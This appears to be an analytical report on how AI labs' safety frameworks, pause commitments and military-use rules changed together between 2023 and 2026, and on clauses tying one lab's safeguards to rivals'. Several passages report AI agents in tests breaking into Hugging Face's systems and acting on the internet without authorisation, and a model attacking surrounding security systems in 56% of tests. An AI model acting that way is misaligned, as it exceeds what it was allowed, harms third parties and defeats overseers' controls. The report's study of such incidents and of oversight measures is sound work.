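# Why AI labs' safety commitments tend to shift together and what that means for risk

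## What AI labs have promised, and what it means for promises to shift together

The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called labs, publish safety frameworks, which are documents that promise how they will test those models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework that September. Since then the labs have revised their frameworks many times, often at about the same time and in the same direction.

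At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Only three had already done so: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies have since joined the Seoul commitments. By the time of the report's 2025 edition, twelve companies had published a framework. The table draws on that edition for five of them. The other seven are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

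| Lab | Safety framework | Name for its thresholds | Dangers covered in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability Thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
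| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Quantitative thresholds | Malicious use; loss of control |

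### One threshold, from test to pause

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the lab promises stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters that block harmful requests or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. Many labs add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release until adequate safeguards are in place. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

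OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for the danger of cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

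Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive checks by human experts. The committee then judges the evidence as a whole, so a high score does not automatically mean that the model has reached the threshold. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it promises to "halt further development".

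OpenAI had to apply these rules to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking ability. Because of that incident, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks, but on 18 August OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold.

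On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests that deliberately gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September.

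So the threshold did trigger extra protection, and it slowed the company down, but the halt was only partial. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the stricter controls while other work waited. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this fell short of the promise to halt, because the promise applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate.

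### What makes the promises voluntary

When people call a safety framework voluntary, they usually mean that the lab has this discretion. The lab writes its own commitment, judges whether it has kept it, and can amend it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens by calling itself a voluntary framework. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, though in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not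 cover whether the resulting decisions were good. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

A small episode from 2024 shows how the three powers work together. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several points on which it fell short of the first version, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in the new version it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the lapse. Still, Anthropic itself decided how much missing the deadline mattered and what the next deadline would be.

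Labs' safety commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passages that METR reproduces, requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but leaves the developer to describe which thresholds it uses. OpenAI (2026) responded to this law and to European rules by publishing a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The labs' frameworks have also influenced the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. A lab covered by the Californian law must now have a framework, but it still has wide freedom over where to set a threshold, how strong a safeguard must be, and whether to promise a pause.

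### Four things that are easy to confuse

Labs' promises shift together when two or more labs change what they promise, or how they act on it, at about the same time and in the same direction. Similar timing, similar direction, similar wording and one lab's influence on another can each occur without the others. Discussion of the subject often confuses shifting together with similar wording or influence, and tends to treat timing and direction as the same thing.

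Two labs with nearly identical safety frameworks could revise them in opposite directions next month, so similar wording at a given moment doesn't show that their promises shift together. Most of the large labs have thresholds for biological weapons and for cyberattacks, and most describe them in similar terms. Some of this similarity comes from borrowing. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Labs can also arrive at similar text because they all worked from METR's proposal or signed the same commitments in Seoul.

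Labs' safety commitments may change at the same time without the changes having anything else in common. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its definition of automated AI research and gave its trust the power to request outside reviews. Google DeepMind introduced a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas of risk that same month, according to a note added to its post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Counting revisions by date alone would group these changes together, although the two labs were working on different problems.

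Labs can make changes in the same direction months apart. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Both pauses were moves towards caution, but they restricted different activities.

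The hardest thing to establish is that one lab's change caused another's, meaning that the second lab would have acted differently if the first had done nothing. On 2 September 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after OpenAI had done the same. "Follows" is correct about the order of events, but it is less clear that OpenAI's pause caused Anthropic's, because AI agents in test environments at both companies had taken unauthorised action on the internet. OpenAI's pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to pause, or made others expect it to, but Anthropic may also have been reacting to its own incidents and would have paused anyway. In the second case the two pauses have a common cause, meaning a single event or condition that moves several organisations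 at once, and neither lab need have influenced the other. Influence can also produce opposite moves, as when a lab tightens its rules to stand out from a rival that has loosened them.

A shift can strengthen a promise, for example by adding a threshold or more frequent testing, or weaken it, for example by removing a condition for pausing. A single revision often does both, so it is safer to judge each promise separately than to label the whole document. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy did both. The original policy, as GovAI recounts, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the current version, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. The rewrite also added regular public reports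 on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

A lab can also become more cautious in practice while its written promise stays the same or gets weaker. In April 2026, just over five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. A record of shifts therefore has to include both what labs do and what they promise in writing.

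### Separate decisions as independent bets

There is a serious argument that having several labs make separate decisions about safety is itself a protection. If so, shifts of this kind matter more when labs make them together.

Nobody yet knows which tests will reveal a dangerous ability in time, or which safeguards will hold. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or what protections will be needed. Given this uncertainty, if every lab followed the same policy, they would all miss any danger the policy missed. If each lab instead used its own staff, tests and view of what could go wrong, one of them would probably still be wrong about something important, but the others wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake.

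Suppose one lab's test for hacking ability has a flaw, and the lab releases a model that it should have held back. A second lab, using a different test, finds the same ability in a comparable model, withholds it and publishes the finding. The first lab can now restrict its model, and governments know what to look for. The second lab can also give its model to the people who maintain important software, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI lists this kind of defensive use among the purposes of models with advanced cyber abilities. Over time, differences between labs also produce evidence that a uniform industry could not, because researchers can compare safeguards that failed with safeguards that worked.

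In this form, the argument holds even if no lab is unusually wise or well-meaning and every lab makes mistakes, as long as they seldom all make the same mistake at once. Each lab's decisions still matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards a model's developers put in place, and that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. If so much depends on individual decisions, it seems prudent for labs not to all decide in the same way.

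The argument assumes that the labs' errors are unrelated, so finding a mistake at one lab would be little or no evidence about whether the others had made it too. For that to be true, the labs would have to use different tests, consult different experts and face different pressures when they decide whether to release a model.

It also assumes that one lab's success can protect the rest. In the hacking example, the second lab's discovery helped because the first lab heard of it in time and acted on it, and because defenders could use the second lab's model against attacks made with the first lab's model. Without some such way for the second lab's work to help others, the first lab's model would remain as dangerous as before, however well the second lab had handled its own.

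## How the labs' published policies changed from 2023 to 2026

The argument for having several independent labs assumes that they decide separately, so their past behavior matters. The public record covers a little over three years. Most of the labs adopted safety frameworks between 2023 and 2025, and some later loosened parts of them. In the second half of 2026, the leading labs became more cautious at nearly the same time.

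The table lists the main changes, including those to the labs' rules on military use, which are separate from their safety frameworks. A change counts as tighter if the lab promised or did more to limit danger, looser if it promised less, and mixed if it did both.

| Date | Lab | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First safety framework, with a pause commitment | Tighter |
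| December 2023 | OpenAI | First safety framework | Tighter |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Looser |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First safety framework | Tighter |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Promise in Seoul to publish frameworks | Tighter |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allows some intelligence work by government agencies | Looser |
| November 2024 | Meta | Lets US defence and security agencies use its Llama models | Looser |
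| February 2025 | Meta and others | First safety frameworks | Tighter |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Second version of its framework | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge against weapons and some surveillance | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Second version of its framework | Mixed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation to its framework | Tighter |
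| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes its pause commitment, adds risk reports | Mixed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude | Unchanged, under pressure |
| April 2026 | Meta | Adds loss of control to its framework | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some training | Tighter |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Pauses some training, promises access for evaluators | Tighter |
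| September 2026 | Four labs | Leaders back slower development | Tighter, in words |
| September 2026 | Six companies | Sign the White House accord | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pauses general release of new advanced models | Tighter |

### First frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, partly hoping that other companies would write similar policies. In February 2026, it counted this as one of the policy's successes, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, on 18 December 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months to publish its first Frontier Safety Framework, on 17 May 2024. That was four days before the companies announced their commitments in Seoul, so Google DeepMind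 may have been preparing for the summit as much as following Anthropic.

In Seoul, the companies without a framework promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published early, in mid-2024, but most of the others waited for the deadline. Meta's framework came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and xAI published theirs the same month, though xAI's was only a draft. More new frameworks came out that month than in any other because the companies had agreed on the date nine months earlier, and they could have met it without looking at one another's work.

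Meta's framework also included a pause commitment. The company promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold until safeguards had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold.

Google DeepMind revised its existing framework on 4 February. The new version recommended a level of security against theft for each capability threshold, whereas the first had listed security levels without tying them to particular dangers. It also set out a more regular procedure for choosing safeguards before release and included the company's first plan for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model hides its real aims from its developers. These changes made the framework more demanding, but Google DeepMind also described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what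 other companies did. Anthropic made much the same change a year later, and it received far more attention.

### Revisions in different directions in 2025

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025. The first version had graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of danger. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or below. The second version dropped the two lower grades and allows OpenAI to release a model graded high if it has sufficient safeguards. The two release rules are closer than they look, because under the old one OpenAI scored models after applying safeguards.

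OpenAI added AI self-improvement to the list of dangers it tracks. It removed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, and left that problem to its rules for users and for model behaviour. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Five months later, in September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended formal safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, before any public release. The new threshold is evidence against the view that labs always copy one another, because another leading lab had just removed persuasion from its own framework.

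In practice, the labs were becoming more careful about biological weapons. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High capability in biology. At the start of August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The three announcements came within about ten weeks.

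None of the three labs had proof that its model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic describes the problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because better models exist by the time such trials finish. Labs whose models were improving at similar rates would reach this point at similar times, even if they ignored one another.

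Meta made its main revision in April 2026, around the launch of its Muse Spark model. It replaced the 2025 document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause. GovAI points out that every version of the policy had a footnote allowing Anthropic to loosen its safeguards because of what other developers were doing. In 2023 the footnote applied only to an extreme emergency, but Anthropic widened it in the second version, published in October 2024. The old promise read as unconditional in the main text, and people often describe it that way. Many readers took it as binding, and in GovAI's view Anthropic failed to correct them.

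The bigger change was that Anthropic now starts from less demanding safeguards and will raise them if other companies raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Its old policy started from demanding safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals did less. For example, Anthropic used to promise that once its models reached a future level of ability, it would have security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing them. The new policy makes that level of security a recommendation to the industry instead.

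Anthropic also raised the threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, extra duties began when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic removed references to radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyber operations without explanation, but it added the danger of sabotage by its own models and kept all its existing protections. It promised a public risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

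GovAI initially disliked the new version but came to view it more favourably, reasoning that honesty about a constraint is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. It still worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing. This fear was reasonable because many of them had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. However, OpenAI did not drop its promise to halt at the Critical threshold, and partly applied it to Astra in August 2026.

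The general loosening was under way by early 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 was the most visible step in this direction, but it came last of the three.

### The end of the bans on military use

The labs' rules on military work changed more uniformly. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had published rules that excluded much or all of it. Thirteen months later, all four had relaxed them.

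Between January 2024 and February 2025, four labs loosened their restrictions on military or intelligence uses of AI. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In June, Anthropic announced that it could make exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example to let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns and domestic surveillance. In November, Meta exempted US agencies working on defence and national security, along with their contractors, from the ban on military use in its Llama licence. On 4 February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google DeepMind published its revised safety framework the same day.

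All four labs loosened their policies, but in different ways. OpenAI and Google deleted a prohibition, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs for ordinary customers and made exceptions for particular governments. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The pattern broke in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new safety framework, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to agree, but Amodei declined. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label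 the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Its contract allowed any lawful use, though OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

Claude was already in use on classified military networks by this time, so Anthropic had not returned to its position of early 2024. It kept its remaining limits, even though this hurt the company considerably, while a direct competitor reached a deal. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise the same week.

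Labs may find it harder to tighten these rules in future. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval. A lab could still loosen its limits whenever it liked, but it might need the government's consent to restrict a model already in military use.

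### The turn towards caution in summer 2026

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff from competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Two companies endorsed the statement within hours.

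The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask any lab to slow down. Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The request was modest enough for people at rival companies to sign without criticising their employers, so their signatures are stronger evidence that they shared this concern than that they agreed on a plan.

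Action came next, with OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's by 2 September. The most striking day was Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence in US Eastern time:

- At 10 a.m., Amodei published an essay arguing that the labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.
- About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI under the name SpaceXAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." Musk had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown.
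- At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed work.

The labs had rarely agreed on anything so publicly, but the four men committed to different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that this has happened. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes three steps. First, each lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic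 governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step was the only one a lab could take alone, and Anthropic committed to it that day. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) described the outside evaluators' access as permanent. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or a competition-law exemption before working on safety.

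Some of that Saturday's announcements were not responses to the essay. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but Berkowitz notes that the interview was recorded on Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared. All the labs also faced other pressures. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, members of Congress were demanding action, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected a ploy to win favourable regulation and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

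The next joint step came from the White House. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord expects of each company:

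1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

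The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

None of these four layers limited how fast a company may develop AI, although four labs had endorsed slower development seventeen days earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the pledge also rests on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas Amodei had proposed joint limits. A company can satisfy the third layer with an ordinary outside auditor, who need not have the access of an employee. The accord added Meta and NVIDIA, whose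 leaders were not among the four on 12 September, but its commitments were weaker for every company.

### What the labs had carried out by December 2026

Anthropic acted on its evaluator pledge within five weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

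The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR used a right it had negotiated to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. So outsiders have the judgement of people who saw far more than the public can, and they know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

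It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to follow. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported progress towards becoming an embedded evaluator. Apollo argues for the practice on the grounds that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason for OpenAI to keep its promise, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

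The government's AI task force had started work and told labs to report incidents by mid-October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord moved more slowly. It had set no dates, and the six companies agreed on some only when they met the task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

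The deadline for the board committees is less firm. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has reached a conclusion about its models.

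The clearest steps towards slowing down were the labs' own pauses. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's first one came before the statements of 12 September, so the agreement that day can't have caused them. Anthropic's pause on general releases came later, at the end of November. Joint limits on the pace of development remained a proposal. In November, Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

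### What a record of dates can establish

A dated record can rule out some explanations. The order of events shows that Anthropic did not begin the loosening of safety frameworks in February 2026, and that two labs had already paused some training before four labs praised slower development. On 12 September, Musk and Altman referred to Amodei by name and Hassabis referred to his essay, so there is little doubt that all three were responding to the essay. But their statements that day don't show that they would have developed AI any faster if Amodei had published nothing.

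Most of the other cases are weaker, because labs change their policies so often that some changes will coincide by chance. Suppose that four labs act independently and each has a one-in-six chance of changing a safety policy in any given month, or about two changes a year. The chance that at least two of them make a change in a particular month is about 13%, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 82%. If every change is equally likely to be tighter or looser, there is still about a 60% chance that at least two labs will move in the same direction in the same month at some point in the year. The assumed rate is plausible, as Anthropic alone issued nine versions of its policy in under three years.

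Four labs relaxed their military rules within thirteen months, and none tightened them. Chance is a poor explanation for that, or for the nine-hour episode on a Saturday. The labs may have copied one another, competed for the same government contracts, or reacted to the same election and the same security incident. Each of these would produce much the same dates, and with only four or five large labs and a handful of episodes, there are too few comparisons to separate them statistically.

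A writer can also choose events because they fit an expected pattern. One who expected a retreat could accurately list the military reversals, OpenAI's revision and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, stopping in February 2026, while one who expected a race to the top could just as accurately list the first frameworks, the biological safeguards of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. The table above is open to the same objection, since it omits minor revisions and the months when a lab might have followed a rival but did not. A fairer test would define in advance which kinds of change to count, and would give as much weight to the divergence between OpenAI and Google DeepMind over persuasion as to the days when all the labs agreed.

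## Clauses that tie one lab's safeguards to another's

Several labs' frameworks include a competitor clause, a passage that makes the lab's safeguards depend on what other labs do. Most of these clauses let a lab lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, and a few commit the lab to raising them. The clauses explicitly link one lab's decisions to another's, whereas a list of dates can't show whether one decision led to another.

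The clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack this year, and releasing a new model would raise it to 11%. The absolute risk is then 11%, but the model's marginal risk is one percentage point.

Whether a rival's carelessness affects a lab's risk assessment depends on the baseline the lab uses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the lab's own previous model and a competitor's model. A rival's carelessness today makes every other lab's model look safer if the baseline is the rival's current model, but it makes no difference if the baseline is the models of 2023.

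Other industries use marginal risk too, but rarely in this way. In European transport, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, counting the Shanghai AI Lab. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. The references were clearest in those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools, which might include rivals' models. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so a model might not be counted as critical if an attacker could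 use a rival's model equally well.

### What each clause permits

The table sets out the clauses of the three labs that were most explicit.

| Lab and date | What triggers the clause | What the lab may or must do | What the lab must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Must consult government authorities |
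| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | May lower its required safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May decide not to adopt its own | Nothing specific |
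| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards in that area if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer | Must announce the change and share information to support it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | May lower its recommended level of security | Nothing specific |
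| Anthropic, 2026, main text | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal risk | May go ahead | Must publish how it compares with competitors, how this affected its decision, the benefits, and its efforts to win regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026, Appendix A | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards, or one competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Must delay if necessary in the first two cases, and make a significant effort to match the safeguard in the third | Nothing specific |

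Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in September 2025 by removing the sentence that made its adoption of safeguards depend on other developers. The most explicit remaining permission concerned security against theft. Google DeepMind still argued that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its permission, though critics singled it out within a day of publication (Fortune, 2025). Those conditions apply when OpenAI formally changes the safeguards it requires. But rivals' safeguards can also affect an ordinary release decision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Weak safeguards elsewhere could therefore help OpenAI's own safeguards pass, and its promise to announce an adjustment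 would not clearly apply.

OpenAI's competitor clause probably still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, it promised to develop the framework further but did not mention the clause. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safety during training as a work in progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has stronger disclosure rules than earlier versions. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This makes it harder to hide a large risk by reporting only the small marginal one,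 but it does not oblige the company to reduce the risk.

### The case for lowering a safeguard

The labs' argument is clearest for an attacker who needs only one model. Suppose Lab A releases an unprotected model that gives a terrorist group a 10% chance of building a biological weapon. Lab B has an equally capable model, but its safeguards cut the chance to 1%. A group that knows this will use Lab A's model, so its chance of success is 10% whether or not Lab B keeps its safeguards. The safeguards then make nobody safer, but Lab B still pays for filters and turns away some legitimate customers.

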